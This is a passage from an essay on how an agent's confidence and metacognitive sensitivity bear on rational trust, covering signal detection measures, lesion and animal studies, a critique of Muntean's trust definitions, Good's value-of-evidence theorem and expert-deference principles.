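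On this account, Reid's confidence is a conclusion she draws about herself from evidence, and her colleagues can draw conclusions about her in the same way. The assistant who secretly marks Cole's reports is a Confidence-rater in this sense, because the equations don't depend on whether X_conf belongs to Cole or to the assistant.

Reid and an outside judge have different evidence. Fleming and Daw expect the correlation to be lower between two people than within one, which gives the outside judge an advantage. If a colleague were as skilled as Reid and made errors independent of hers, the colleague would detect 57% of Reid's errors. Reid herself would detect only 30% if her own correlation were 0.6. But the colleague would have to read every scan, which Reid has already done. The advantage disappears if the same blur or the same training misleads both doctors. With a correlation of 0.9, the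 colleague would detect only 13% of Reid's errors, and her agreement would be a poor reason to trust Reid more.

A patient who can't read scans has no X_conf. If he knows Reid's record, he can be 84% confident in each of her readings, but he can't be more confident in one than in another. Trust based on a task record is thus the same inference, made with the least evidence about the particular case. When Reid tells him how confident she is, he gains some of that evidence.

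Someone who relies on an agent's confidence also takes on any mistakes in the agent's assumptions about itself. In the first-order example, an agent with X_act at 0.5 was 73% confident because it correctly assumed σ was 1. If σ were really 1.5, the right figure would be 61%. Fleming and Daw simulated a second-order agent with fixed noise and produced many patterns of over- and underconfidence by varying only its beliefs about that noise. In the first-order model, a wrong belief about σ changes the percentages but not how the agent ranks cases by confidence, so it would still refer the right scans to a colleague.

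Experiments show both good and bad self-assessment. In *Task-optimized models of sensory uncertainty reproduce human confidence judgments*, people bet on their own judgements of a sound's location and pitch, and their bets closely followed the uncertainty a computer model calculated for each sound. In *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence*, Khalvati, Kiani and Rao (2021) studied monkeys that judged the direction of motion and then bet on their answers. The researchers reproduced several known gaps between confidence and accuracy by assuming that the monkeys reasoned in a Bayesian way from incomplete knowledge.

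People also base their confidence on cues that have little to do with being right. Fleming's review reports that people are more confident they will remember words shown in a larger font, though they don't remember them any better. He attributes this to a self-model, a set of largely unconscious beliefs about how one's own mind works, such as that what comes easily is probably correct. An outside judge doesn't feel this ease, so it can't mislead her in the same way, but she also lacks any useful information it carries.

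The equivalence is in what has to be calculated, so people may still use different mechanisms to judge themselves and others. The evidence in Fleming's review is mixed. In one study, people got worse at stating their confidence when they also had to think about someone else's mental states, but not when they had to do an equally demanding task of another kind. This suggests a shared resource. But brain imaging suggests that confidence in one's own decisions and confidence in other people's use distinct networks. The mechanism may not matter much to a trustor, since the equations determine how well either judge can do with the available evidence.

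Other findings challenge the assumption that confidence is a probability of being correct. According to Fleming's review, people give more weight to evidence for their choice than to evidence against it. If both kinds of evidence increase together, their confidence rises but their accuracy doesn't. An artificial neural network trained to classify digits and estimate its own confidence showed the same bias, so it may not be unique to humans. A patient should therefore be wary when Reid is very sure about a scan with strong signs both for and against a tumour.

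Fleming also reports support for the rival view that confidence tracks self-consistency. When a visual illusion biases people's choices, it often biases their confidence too. This view can also explain confidence in matters of taste, where there may be no correct answer.

The three models describe errors that come from random noise, so they leave out illusions and other mistakes that are the same every time. If Reid's teachers taught her that a certain harmless shadow is a tumour, she will repeat the mistake when she checks her diagnosis, but a colleague who trained elsewhere is more likely to notice it.

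## Evidence that accuracy and self-evaluation come apart

In Fleming and Daw's second-order model, two agents can both be 84% accurate while one detects 57% of its errors and the other detects none. If real agents with the same accuracy never differed in metacognition like this, a trustor could learn all she needed from an agent's task record, and Muntean's requirement would add nothing to a demand for accuracy.

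### Calibration, sensitivity and the type 2 curve

Suppose Reid writes a percentage on each report instead of marking the doubtful ones, and only ever uses three percentages. Her 100 readings might look like this:

| Reid's stated confidence | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 49 | 1 | 98% |
| 90% | 27 | 3 | 90% |
| 40% | 8 | 12 | 40% |
| All readings | 84 | 16 | 84% |

The last row is Reid's task record. Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches how often they are right at that level of confidence, and Reid's is perfect. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well her confidence separates her correct readings from her errors. If Cole wrote "84%" on every report, he would also be perfectly calibrated, but he would have no sensitivity. If Reid wrote 70%, 60% and 10% instead of her three figures, she would be badly calibrated but just as sensitive,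 because her readings would stay in the same order of confidence.

Psychologists usually measure sensitivity with a type 2 ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. Type 1 judgements are about the world, and type 2 judgements are about one's own answers. A type 2 hit is a correct answer given with high confidence, and a type 2 false alarm is a wrong answer given with high confidence. Any cut-off for "high" is arbitrary, so the curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every cut-off. If only 98% confidence counts as high, Reid's hit rate is 49 in 84 (58%) and her false-alarm rate is 1 in 16 (6%). If 90% confidence also counts, her hit rate rises to 90% and her false-alarm rate to 25%.

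If we plot Reid's hit rates against her false-alarm rates and join the points to the corners of the graph, the area under the curve is 0.87. This means there is an 87% chance that she gave higher confidence to a randomly chosen correct reading than to a randomly chosen error, counting ties as half. Cole's area is 0.5, which is what chance would give. Lund, who can only mark a reading or leave it unmarked, has an area of 0.75.

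A simpler measure is the correlation between confidence and accuracy, but Fleming and Lau (2014) warn in *How to measure metacognition* that response biases can distort it. The area under the type 2 ROC curve doesn't depend on whether someone prefers high or low ratings, but it does depend on how hard the task is.

### Correcting for the difficulty of the task

The first-order agent, which makes the best possible use of a single internal variable, judges itself the same way at every level of accuracy. Yet the area under its type 2 curve rises from about 0.66 at 69% accuracy to 0.80 at 84% and 0.90 at 93%. A hospital that compared these areas across doctors could easily conclude that those with the easiest scans knew their own limits best, even if all the doctors judged themselves in the same way.

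The standard correction starts from d′ ("d-prime"), which measures how well someone distinguishes two possibilities. It is the distance between the centres of the two bell curves divided by their standard deviation. The first-order agent with 84% accuracy has curves centred on 1 and −1 with a standard deviation of 1, so its d′ is 2. Meta-d′ is the d′ that would produce the observed type 2 curve if the agent's confidence added no noise. A meta-d′/d′ ratio of 1 means the agent's confidence is as informative as signal detection theory would predict from its decisions. A lower ratio means information was lost on the way to the confidence rating, and a higher one suggests the confidence draws on information the decision didn't use.

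If Reid's scans have two possible answers, her d′ is about 2. A first-order agent would need a d′ of about 2.7 to reach her area of 0.87, so her ratio is roughly 1.3. Researchers fit the whole curve, which would give a somewhat different figure. A ratio above 1 agrees with the earlier finding that some of her evidence about her errors did not affect her diagnoses.

Lund's result is more surprising. She judges herself about as well as anyone could with the evidence behind her diagnoses, even though her self-monitoring is less accurate than her diagnosis (75% against 84%). A first-order agent with her diagnostic accuracy would be right about only 73% of its readings if it judged correct and incorrect ones equally reliably.

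The ratio helps show whether self-evaluation varies independently of accuracy. It is less useful to a patient deciding whether to act on a diagnosis, because a doctor's confidence is still informative even if that is partly because her scans are easy.

The correction is also imperfect. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 measures on six existing datasets, the two largest with 466 and 484 participants. When the task got easier, meta-d′ rose by about 2.5 standard deviations on average and the area under the type 2 curve by about 2.3. The ratio fell by about 0.2, so it slightly overcorrects. It also rose somewhat when Rahnev recoded people's ratings to make them look more confident, which an ideal measure wouldn't do.

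A more serious problem is that people's ratios change from day to day. In Rahnev's data on 70 people tested on six days, ratios computed from 50 answers a day agreed poorly across days, with an intraclass correlation of 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement. With 400 answers a day, the correlation was still only 0.42. Random error in the measure is probably not the whole explanation, because within a dataset, ratios from odd-numbered and even-numbered trials agreed well with at least 100 answers. A cruder measure, the difference between average confidence on correct and on wrong answers, reached a correlation of 0.75 across days, but it depends heavily on the difficulty of the task. It might therefore work better than the ratio in a hospital whose doctors all read similar scans.

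### People with the same record

The most direct test of the premise is to hold people's accuracy constant and see whether their self-evaluation still varies. *Relating Introspective Accuracy to Individual Differences in Brain Structure* (Fleming, 2010) reports such an experiment with 32 healthy people. They saw two brief displays of striped patches, said which display contained a patch with higher contrast, and rated their confidence from one to six. A computer kept adjusting the contrast so that everyone was right between 70% and 74% of the time.

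The area under the type 2 curve ranged from 0.55 to 0.75. A first-order agent with 71% accuracy would score about 0.68. People with almost identical accuracy ranged from hardly knowing which of their answers were wrong to knowing about as well as their evidence allowed, or slightly better. The small differences in accuracy didn't predict these scores (r = −0.21, not statistically significant). Scores from two halves of each person's answers correlated at 0.69, so the variation was not just noise. Given Rahnev's evidence, though, some of the variation might have disappeared a week later.

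The computer kept the records equal by giving people with weaker eyesight easier displays. This doesn't undermine the premise, which is about agents with the same record, not the same eyesight. But the experiment doesn't measure how much a record reveals about self-evaluation when accuracy varies. It probably reveals something, since Rahnev's results suggest that, other things being equal, the confidence of an agent who is right 95% of the time will separate correct answers from errors better than that of an agent who is right 70% of the time. But we can't use the record to choose between two agents who are both right 71% of the time.

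Participants with better self-evaluation had more grey matter in the right anterior prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead. The volume of this region didn't correlate with task performance or overall confidence. This suggests that self-evaluation may have its own basis in the brain, but the finding is a correlation in a small sample. Rahnev warns that these measures are unstable from day to day, which makes their correlations with brain structure especially noisy, and that reliable results may need very large samples.

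### Being right without betting on it

Some people do well at a task while apparently not knowing it. Scientific American's *Betting on Consciousness* describes experiments that Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey published in 2007. One participant, GY, had blindsight after a car accident damaged visual areas of his brain. He denied seeing stimuli in part of his visual field and insisted that he was guessing, yet he correctly said whether a faint pattern was present in 70% of trials, where chance was 50%. After each answer he bet a small or large amount on it. At 70% accuracy he would have earned the most by always betting high, but he bet high after only 48% of his correct answers. When he was aware of the stimulus, he bet high much as anyone else would.

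In a second experiment, people studied strings of letters that followed a hidden rule and then judged whether new strings followed it. They were right 81% of the time, and they bet high after 45% of their correct answers and 32% of their wrong ones. These figures give a type 2 area of only about 0.57. About 86% of high-bet answers were correct, compared with about 78% of low-bet answers, so the bets carried a little information about accuracy. The larger failure was poor calibration, since people would have profited from betting high even on the answers they doubted. We can't separate poor sensitivity from poor calibration in GY's case using the 48% alone, because his sensitivity also depends on how often he bet high after wrong answers.

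Persaud and his colleagues concluded that their participants weren't aware of being right. *Absence of advantageous wagering does not mean that awareness is fully abolished* (2010) objects that the statistical test behind this conclusion can't allow for bets that are partly independent of accuracy. *Post-decision wagering* (Persaud, 2009) discusses two other objections. Colin Clifford and colleagues showed that a signal detection model could reproduce GY's behaviour using the same sensory information for his answers and his bets. Aaron Schurger and Shlomi Sher suggested that people may bet low because they dislike losses more than they like equal gains. Zoltan Dienes and Anil Seth later found that risk-averse people bet differently in the letter-string task, though risk aversion didn't predict the confidence they stated in words.

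Persaud replies to Clifford that, even if GY used the same information for his answers and his bets, he used it well for the answers and badly for the bets, which is hard to explain unless he lacked awareness. An ordinary reluctance to bet on faint impressions might also explain it. Someone deciding whether to trust GY can leave that question open. If she believed him when he said he was guessing, she would ignore answers that were right 70% of the time, whether he lacked awareness or was merely cautious.

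Researchers have also reported the reverse pattern, which they call "blind insight". According to PsyPost (2014), people whose decisions were no better than chance still gave confidence ratings that distinguished their correct decisions from their errors as reliably as the ratings of accurate decision makers did. A first-order model can't easily explain this, because in such a model evidence too weak to support a decision is also too weak to support a judgement about it. If the result is sound, performing at chance doesn't show that an agent lacks metacognition.

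### Brain damage and inactivation

If accuracy and self-evaluation depend on partly different processes, brain damage should sometimes impair one and spare the other. *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions* (Fleming, Ryu and colleagues, 2014) reports a study of seven patients with damage to the anterior prefrontal cortex, 11 with damage to the temporal lobe and 19 healthy people. In a perceptual task, participants chose which of two circles contained more dots. In a memory task, they studied 50 words and then picked the familiar word from each of a series of pairs. They answered 200 questions of each kind and rated their confidence in each answer.

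All three groups were right on about 65% of the dot questions and were about equally confident on average. But the average ratio meta-d′/d′ was 0.46 in the prefrontal group, compared with 0.84 in the temporal lobe group and 0.88 in the healthy group. To notice anything unusual about the prefrontal patients, an observer would have had to compare their confidence with their answers question by question.

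The group had only seven patients, and their lesions extended beyond the anterior prefrontal cortex. Their difference from healthy people was clear (P = 0.001), but their difference from the temporal lobe patients was borderline (P = 0.059 on one test and 0.044 on another). Adjusting for IQ, gender and lesion volume didn't change the main result.

Animal experiments can go further by comparing an individual with itself. In *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence*, Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014) trained ten rats to smell a mixture of two odours and go left or right depending on which was stronger. Rats got water after an unpredictable delay if they chose correctly and nothing if they chose wrongly, but they could find out that they were wrong only by waiting. The researchers withheld the water on 10–15% of correct trials to measure how long rats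 would wait when they were right as well as when they were wrong.

A rat that is confident should wait longer. If C is the probability that its choice was correct, its best waiting time is:

WT = τ ln[ (C / (1 − C)) × ((1 − κτ) / κτ) ]

Here τ describes how the delays are distributed (1.5 seconds in this experiment), and κ is the average rate of reward, which the rat gives up by waiting instead of starting a new trial. If κτ is 0.2, for example, the rat should wait about 5.4 seconds when it is 90% confident and 2.7 seconds when it is 60% confident. The rats' waiting times followed the model closely. Their accuracy rose with waiting time, from chance on the shortest waits to nearly perfect on the longest.

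The researchers then used a drug to silence the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies above the eyes, on alternate days. The rats chose as accurately as before, and their average waiting time didn't change. But they waited less after correct choices and longer after wrong ones, so waiting became a worse guide to whether they were right. This result comes from four rats, because in five others the tubes that delivered the drug missed the target. In three of those five, the drug changed neither accuracy nor waiting. In the other two, it reached an area that processes smells and made their choices worse.

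This is strong evidence for the premise, since each rat was equally accurate with and without the drug and differed only in how well its behaviour reflected its chances of being right. It doesn't show that the orbitofrontal cortex computes confidence, and Lak and colleagues think it more likely that other areas compute it and pass it on. If so, the drug may have stopped the rats' monitoring from controlling their behaviour without impairing the monitoring itself.

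Evidence from temporarily disrupting the human brain is weaker. In 2010, Rounis and colleagues applied magnetic pulses to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper side of the frontal lobe. Fleming's 2010 paper cites their finding that the pulses made people's reports of their own awareness less sensitive to whether they were right, without affecting task performance. Bor and colleagues failed to replicate the effect in 2017. The pulses may have no such effect, or one too small or variable to find easily, so it would be unwise to rest the premise on this experiment. The premise doesn't need it, because it makes no claim about where in the brain self-evaluation happens.

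### One skill or several

The prefrontal patients who judged their dot answers badly judged their memory answers about as well as healthy people did, with an average ratio of 1.04 compared with 1.09. Fleming and colleagues conclude that self-evaluation depends on at least partly different brain systems in different domains. They also note that judging perception may simply be harder, in which case damage to a single shared system could show up there first. To rule this out, researchers would need to find patients with the opposite pattern. The patients' memory self-evaluation may also have been impaired at first and then recovered, since the researchers tested them at least six months after surgery.

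*Thinking about thinking*, a meta-analysis of brain-imaging studies, also found different neural correlates for different domains. But *Mnemonic Introspection in Macaques Is Dependent on Superior Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex* (Kwok, Cai and Buckley, 2019) found that macaques needed part of the prefrontal cortex to evaluate their own memories, though not the orbitofrontal cortex, which rats needed to match their waiting time to their confidence. So the prefrontal cortex isn't reserved for judgements about perception, at least in macaques, and no single region seems to handle self-evaluation in every task.

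Researchers have also asked whether people who judge themselves well in one domain do so in others. *Explaining Individual Differences in Metacognitive Monitoring* cites a study in which eight- and nine-year-olds' self-monitoring in arithmetic correlated with their self-monitoring in spelling at 0.42, while younger children showed no such link. Given that correlation, we would expect a child who is one standard deviation above average at recognizing her arithmetic mistakes to be less than half a standard deviation above average at recognizing her spelling mistakes.

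Correlations like this can be too high or too low. *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* explains that they can be inflated when a measure of sensitivity also reflects task performance, because people who do well at both tasks will seem to share a general metacognitive skill even if there isn't one. Unreliable measures make correlations too low. If people took one test in each of two domains on different days, and each test had the reliability of 0.42 that Rahnev found for ratios based on 400 answers, even a perfectly general skill would produce a correlation of only about 0.42. With 50 answers in each domain, it would be about 0.16. A weak correlation is therefore poor evidence that the skill is specific to a domain, and the dispute is still open.

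Some aspects of self-evaluation may carry over between domains more than others. *Metacognitive biases in anxiety-depression and compulsivity extend across perception and memory* links symptoms of anxiety and depression to lower confidence in both perception and memory. A trustor who knows that a colleague is usually underconfident about what she sees might reasonably suspect that she is also underconfident about what she remembers. It is riskier to assume that, because she can pick out her misreadings, she can also pick out her false memories.

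The timing of the judgement may also matter. In *The neural basis of metacognitive ability*, Fleming and Dolan (2012) review evidence that judging an answer already given depends on the lateral prefrontal cortex, while predicting one's performance may depend more on medial areas. Reid's marks are judgements about readings she has already made, so they are weaker evidence that she can tell in advance which cases to decline.

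Trust is relative to a task, and so are the grounds for believing that a trustee knows her own limits. If Reid moves to a clinic and starts taking patients' histories from memory, her five years of well-placed marks on scans give some reason to expect that she will notice her mistakes there too, but probably not enough to stop checking the notes. The head of department should compare Reid's confidence with the outcomes again in the new job, and will need at least a hundred cases, preferably spread over many days, to learn much from the comparison.

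## When does an agent's confidence make trust in it rational?

Reid's confidence separates her correct readings from her errors, and Cole's doesn't. This seems to be a good reason to trust Reid more, but it is surprisingly hard to state in terms of probabilities. An agent's confidence can help the trustor choose when to rely on the agent, and this explains when trust is rational better than Muntean's proposal does. Muntean proposes that confidence makes trust rational by making the agent more likely to be right, but confidence can't do that on average.

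### Muntean's definitions

Muntean begins with trust that rests on accuracy alone. As before, d is the true state of the world, a is the decision of the trustee A, and X_act is the internal variable behind the decision. His first definition is:

Accuracy-Trust: H's trust in A is rational when t_acc = P(a = d | a, M, θ, X_act) ≥ T_acc

M is A's model of the world, θ stands for the model's parameters, and T_acc is the threshold for being accurate enough. Muntean calls this a conditional probability, so the formula here has a vertical bar where his has a comma. The comma would make it the probability that all of these things are true together, and no agent could then reach the threshold, because X_act varies continuously and the probability of any exact value is zero.

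He then adds X_conf, the variable that informs A's confidence:

Confidence-Trust: H's trust in A is rational when t_acc ≤ t_conf, where t_conf = P(a = d | a, M, θ, X_act, X_conf)

Muntean says that Accuracy-Trust requires no metacognition from A. But the formula for Accuracy-Trust is the same as Fleming and Daw's formula for confidence when X_act is the agent's only internal variable. In the earlier example, where X_act is 0.5, t_acc is therefore 73%, the same as the first-order agent's confidence. So Muntean is comparing two kinds of confidence. To measure accuracy as a record of task performance, we would have to leave X_act out of the formula.

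### Why confidence can't make an agent right more often

An agent's overall chance of being right is the average of its chances in different kinds of case, weighted by how often each kind occurs (the law of total probability). Reid is right in 95% of the 80 cases she leaves unmarked and in 40% of the 20 she marks. Her weighted average is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 40% = 84%, which is her overall record. Her marks sort her successes and failures but don't change how many there are.

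The same is true of Muntean's formula. If we average t_conf over all the values X_conf might take, given everything else, we get t_acc back:

E[t_conf | a, M, θ, X_act] = t_acc

If some values of X_conf raise the probability that A is right, others must lower it. An agent can meet Muntean's condition in every case only if t_conf always equals t_acc, in which case X_conf adds nothing to X_act.

Suppose that X_act and X_conf are independent given the truth, that both have a noise level of 1, and that X_act is 0.5. Then t_acc is 73%. If X_conf is 1, t_conf rises to 95% and A meets the condition, but if X_conf is −1, t_conf falls to 27% and A fails it. In the second case, though, A has learned that it is probably wrong, which H would want to know.

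Muntean could reply that the verdict is correct, because H shouldn't rely on a decision that A itself thinks is probably wrong. That is good advice about this decision, but Confidence-Trust supports it for the wrong reason. It compares A's chance of being right with and without X_conf, but H needs to know whether that chance is high enough for what is at stake. If X_conf lowers the chance from 90% to 85%, A fails the condition, even though 85% may be high enough. If X_conf raises it from 55% to 60%, A passes, though few people would agree to surgery on those odds. And if we read the definition as a verdict on Reid herself, her doubts count against her, when they are the main reason to prefer her to Cole.

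Averaging over cases doesn't help, because t_conf then equals t_acc for every agent, so every agent passes. Even an agent whose confidence is worthless passes. If Cole flips a coin to decide whether to write "sure" or "unsure" on each report, his stated confidence is unrelated to whether he is right, so t_conf always equals t_acc. A stricter definition could require t_conf to be greater than t_acc, but no agent would meet it on average.

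The definition also can't distinguish Cole's coin from the confidence of a first-order agent. A first-order agent's X_conf is just a copy of its X_act, so t_conf again equals t_acc in every case. Yet such an agent's low confidence does help to identify its errors. It seems to add nothing only because the formula already takes X_act as known, and anyone who knew X_act could work out the confidence for herself. H doesn't know X_act. She hears a decision and perhaps a statement of confidence, so a definition of her rational trust should use probabilities that depend on what she hears. (Whether she must also know something about A's internal processes is a separate question.)

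Muntean's last definition adds a moral variable, X_eth, from which an artificial agent calculates how confident it is that its action is morally right:

Moral-Confidence-Trust: H's trust in A is rational when P(a = d | a, M, θ, X_act) ≤ P(a = d | a, M, θ, X_eth, X_act, X_conf)

He suggests treating X_eth and X_act as uncorrelated, in line with the division between "is" and "ought". But if X_eth carries no information about the facts, directly or through the other variables, it can't change the probability that A is right about the facts. It drops out of the formula, leaving Confidence-Trust, which an agent with appalling moral judgement could satisfy as easily as one with excellent moral judgement. If X_eth did carry information about whether a scan shows a tumour, it would help only as more evidence about the tumour.

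Muntean writes that H would trust an agent whose action is better both "morally and factually", but his formula measures only factual accuracy. He offers the idea as a project for future research. H could account for morality by requiring a high enough probability that the action is morally permissible, as well as a high enough probability that A is right. She could also count a moral wrong among the downsides of relying on A.

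### Confidence as evidence for the trustor's choice

A similar puzzle about evidence arose in the 1950s. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes how the philosopher A. J. Ayer imagined betting on a horse called Eclipse. We can work out the probability that Eclipse will win given only that the champion jockey is riding, or given everything we know about the race. On the view of probability that Ayer was criticising, both figures are correct relative to their evidence. The puzzle is why we should prefer to base our bet on the second.

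Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician, had asked much the same question in 1931. In her example, someone has drawn a card from a full pack and laid it face down. The probability that it is a court card (a jack, queen or king) is 3/13, or about 23%. We notice a mark on its back, and we know that only a fifth of the marked cards are court cards. The probability falls to 20%, which is the better figure to use. Evidence can therefore improve a probability while lowering it, which Muntean's inequality doesn't allow for.

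The statistician I. J. Good gave the best-known answer in 1967, although Torsell shows that Hosiasson, Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage had all given related arguments earlier. Good proved that someone who maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing. Let j stand for the possible acts and k for the possible pieces of evidence. Let f(j, k) be the expected payoff of act j if the evidence is k, multiplied by the probability of k. Then:

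Σ_k max_j f(j, k) ≥ max_j Σ_k f(j, k)

On the left, the person chooses the best act for each piece of evidence, while on the right she chooses one act and sticks to it whatever the evidence turns out to be. The left side can't be smaller, because she could choose that same act every time. It is larger unless one act is best whatever the evidence.

Suppose the hospital gains 1 if it relies on a correct reading, loses 4 if it relies on a wrong one, and gets 0 if it doesn't rely on the reading at all. Its evidence is whether Reid has marked the scan:

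| | Unmarked (80% of scans) | Marked (20% of scans) | Total per scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on the reading | 0.76 − 4 × 0.04 = 0.60 | 0.08 − 4 × 0.12 = −0.40 | 0.20 |
| Don't rely on it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Choose the better act in each column | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |

Reid is right as often as before, but her marks triple the hospital's expected payoff from relying on her. Lund's less reliable marks raise the expected payoff to 0.47. Cole gives the hospital no information about which judgments to trust, so the expected payoff stays at 0.20. Although the three doctors have the same record, the hospital now has a clear reason to prefer Reid to Lund and Lund to Cole.

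Even a first-order agent's confidence is useful in this way. Let A be the first-order agent from the earlier example, with d = ±1 and σ = 1. A is right 84.1% of the time.

1. If H always relies on A, she expects 0.841 − 4 × 0.159, or about 0.21 per case.
2. If A's probability of being right in a particular case is p, relying on it yields p − 4(1 − p). This is positive only if p is above 0.8.
3. A's confidence is at least 0.8 when X_act is at least 0.693 away from zero, on either side. This happens in 66.6% of cases.
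4. A is right in 93.2% of those cases. In the rest, it is right only about 66% of the time.
5. If H relies on A only when its confidence is at least 0.8, she expects 0.621 − 4 × 0.045, or about 0.44 per case.

H's expected payoff roughly doubles, although A can't detect any of its own errors. If H knew in advance which answers were right, she would get 0.84, so A's confidence gives her a little over a third of the possible gain over 0.21.

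The value of A's confidence depends on how much a wrong answer costs. The table keeps the same agent and the same gain of 1 for a correct answer:

| Loss from a wrong answer | Confidence H needs | Payoff from always relying | Payoff from relying only when A is confident enough | Share of cases in which H relies on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.68 | 0.68 | 100% |
| 4 | 80% | 0.21 | 0.44 | 67% |
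| 9 | 90% | −0.59 | 0.30 | 48% |
| 99 | 99% | −14.87 | 0.05 | 10% |

If H loses no more from a wrong answer than she gains from a right one, A's confidence doesn't help her decide whether to rely on it, because a first-order agent's confidence never falls below 50% and she would rely on every answer anyway. If she loses 9 from a wrong answer, she should never rely on A when she knows only its record, but she can rationally rely on it in almost half of all cases when she also knows how confident it is. Always relying on A stops being worthwhile at a loss of about 5.3. Below that, A's record alone is enough to make relying on it rational, which supports limiting the possession condition to certain tasks.

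We can now replace Muntean's comparison with a better one. Let c be what A reports about its confidence and p_c be H's probability that A is right, given that report. If H gains G from relying on a right answer and loses L from relying on a wrong one, relying on A after hearing c has an expected payoff of u_c = G p_c − L(1 − p_c). Without any report, she would use A's overall accuracy, p, and expect u = Gp − L(1 − p). A's confidence gives H an additional reason to trust A with this kind of decision when:

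Σ_c P(c) max(0, u_c) > max(0, u)

H should rely on a particular answer from A if p_c is at least L / (G + L). This gives the threshold that Muntean left open in Accuracy-Trust. When the hospital can gain 1 or lose 4, the threshold is 80%. Cole's coin no longer passes, because it can't lead H to a better choice.

The probabilities in this condition are H's. If she has no reason to think that A's reports correlate with its being right, p_c is the same for every report and she has nothing to gain from them, even if A is very good at judging itself. The repaired condition therefore includes the knowledge condition. Like Good's proof, it also assumes that the evidence is free. In the worked example, learning A's confidence is worth at most 0.23 per case to H.

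### Using the report as evidence or taking it at face value

In the worked example, A's confidence was well calibrated, so H could treat "80%" as meaning 80%. Suppose A is otherwise the same but underestimates its noise, taking σ to be 0.5 when it is really 1. It then claims to be at least 80% sure in many cases where it should be much less sure. If H takes these claims at face value, she expects about 0.31 per case, which is less than the 0.44 she could have had but more than the 0.21 she would get by relying on every answer.

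When a wrong answer carries a loss of 9, the same overconfidence makes H worse off. When A says it is at least 90% sure, it is right only 88% of the time. If H relies on A whenever it says this, H loses about 0.15 per case on average and would do better never to rely on A.

Underconfidence can also lower H's payoff. If A takes σ to be 2, it rarely claims to be 80% sure, so H relies on it in only about 4% of cases. With a loss of 4, her expected payoff falls to 0.04, well below what she would get by relying on every answer. When A says it is less than 80% sure, it is right 83.5% of the time.

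A wrong belief about σ doesn't change how A ranks its answers, so H can correct for A's overconfidence or underconfidence once she has learned A's habits. She should rely on the overconfident agent only when it says at least 99.6%, and on the underconfident one whenever it says at least 59%. With either agent, she gets the full 0.44. So a trustor who has compared A's confidence with the outcomes needs A to be sensitive but doesn't need it to be calibrated. A new patient who hears "80%" can't make this correction because she has nothing to compare the figure with. For her, the question is when it is rational to replace her own figure with A's.

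### Reflection and experts who doubt themselves

Philosophers discuss this question under the name of deference. Its subjects go well beyond doctors. *Deference Done Right* counts highly rational agents, objective chances, evidential probabilities and our own present and future credences (degrees of belief) among the experts we might defer to. The best-known principle is Bas van Fraassen's Reflection, which he proposed in 1984 for a person's own future credences. In the general form that later writers use, it says:

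π(q | P = ρ) = ρ(q)

Here π is H's probability function, P is the expert's, whatever it turns out to be, and q is any proposition. Under the principle, if H learns that the expert's probabilities are ρ, she should adopt ρ as her own. On a single question, this means treating the expert as perfectly calibrated. A patient who knew that Reid was right 90% of the time when she wrote "90%" could follow the principle.

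In *The puzzle of the unmarked clock and the new rational reflection principle*, Elga (2013) shows that Reflection fails when the expert doubts its own expertise. In the version he considers, the expert is whatever credence function it would be rational for you to have. You glance at an unmarked clock whose minute hand moves in one-minute jumps. If it reads 12:17, you should perhaps be 99% confident that the time is within a minute of 12:17, and divide that confidence about equally between 12:16, 12:17 and 12:18. But if it reads 12:18, you should be less confident that the time is in that range, since 12:19 is then a serious possibility. So you should think that 99% is certainly not too low and probably too high. Elga compares this with someone who is 99% confident that peace talks will succeed but knows he is often too optimistic and never too pessimistic.

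His other example is an airline pilot, Bill. Ground control warns Bill that there is a 99% chance he is about to run short of oxygen, which would make his credences slightly irrational without his noticing. His air stays normal and he keeps thinking perfectly well, but he would be foolish to be sure of his thinking before anyone tells him that his air is normal.

Reflection allows H to defer only to experts that are certain of being the expert. Let q be the proposition that ρ is the expert's probability function. Given q, H's probability for q is 1. Reflection requires this probability to equal ρ(q), so ρ must also assign q a probability of 1.

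This is doubt about one's own reliability, which differs from doubt about the case. When Reid writes "40%" on a report, she doubts the diagnosis, but she may be sure that 40% is the right figure. After thirty hours awake, she may also doubt the 40%. Reflection allows doubt about the case but not about one's own reliability, so it would forbid complete deference to an agent because the agent has some of the self-criticism that Muntean wants in a trustee.

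McCutcheon (2018), in *Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock*, replies that ideal agents are subject to random error but not systematic error. He argues that Elga and David Christensen ignore this in their earlier discussions of the clock, so their criticisms of Reflection fail. The reply may save Reflection for ideal agents, but it is less help to a trustor, because real trustees make systematic errors, and the better ones know that they might. Bill's problem is that he can't tell whether he is in an ideal state.

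Elga's solution is to keep the spirit of Reflection but change what H adopts. He imagines a panel of purported experts called Cassandra, Merlin and Sherlock. Suppose you learn that Sherlock is the true expert and that many people will carry umbrellas tomorrow. Your credence in rain should not simply be Sherlock's, because Sherlock may not know about the umbrellas. He may not know that he is the true expert either. You should therefore adopt the credences Sherlock would have if he learned what you have learned:

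π(q | P = ρ) = ρ(q | P = ρ)

This principle, New Reflection, lets H defer to Bill or to a tired Reid. But Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, show that it also lets her defer to an expert she knows to be wrong. Suppose H thinks a tumour is 50% likely. The expert will put the probability at 20% if there is a tumour and at 80% if there isn't. Learning the expert's figure would therefore tell H the truth, and it would tell the expert too, so New Reflection is satisfied. But if H let the expert place an even-odds bet on the tumour for her, she would always lose.

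Such an expert is very useful as evidence, because H can do the opposite of what it recommends. Good's theorem implies that she should listen to it, just as she should listen to the over- and underconfident agents. To defer to it, H must also be willing to use its figures as they stand.

### Total Trust

Dorst and colleagues propose that H defers to an expert if, whatever the decision, she would rather base it on the expert's probabilities than on her own. They call this principle Value and compare it to giving someone power of attorney. The expert uses H's utilities, so H only has to judge whose probabilities are better.

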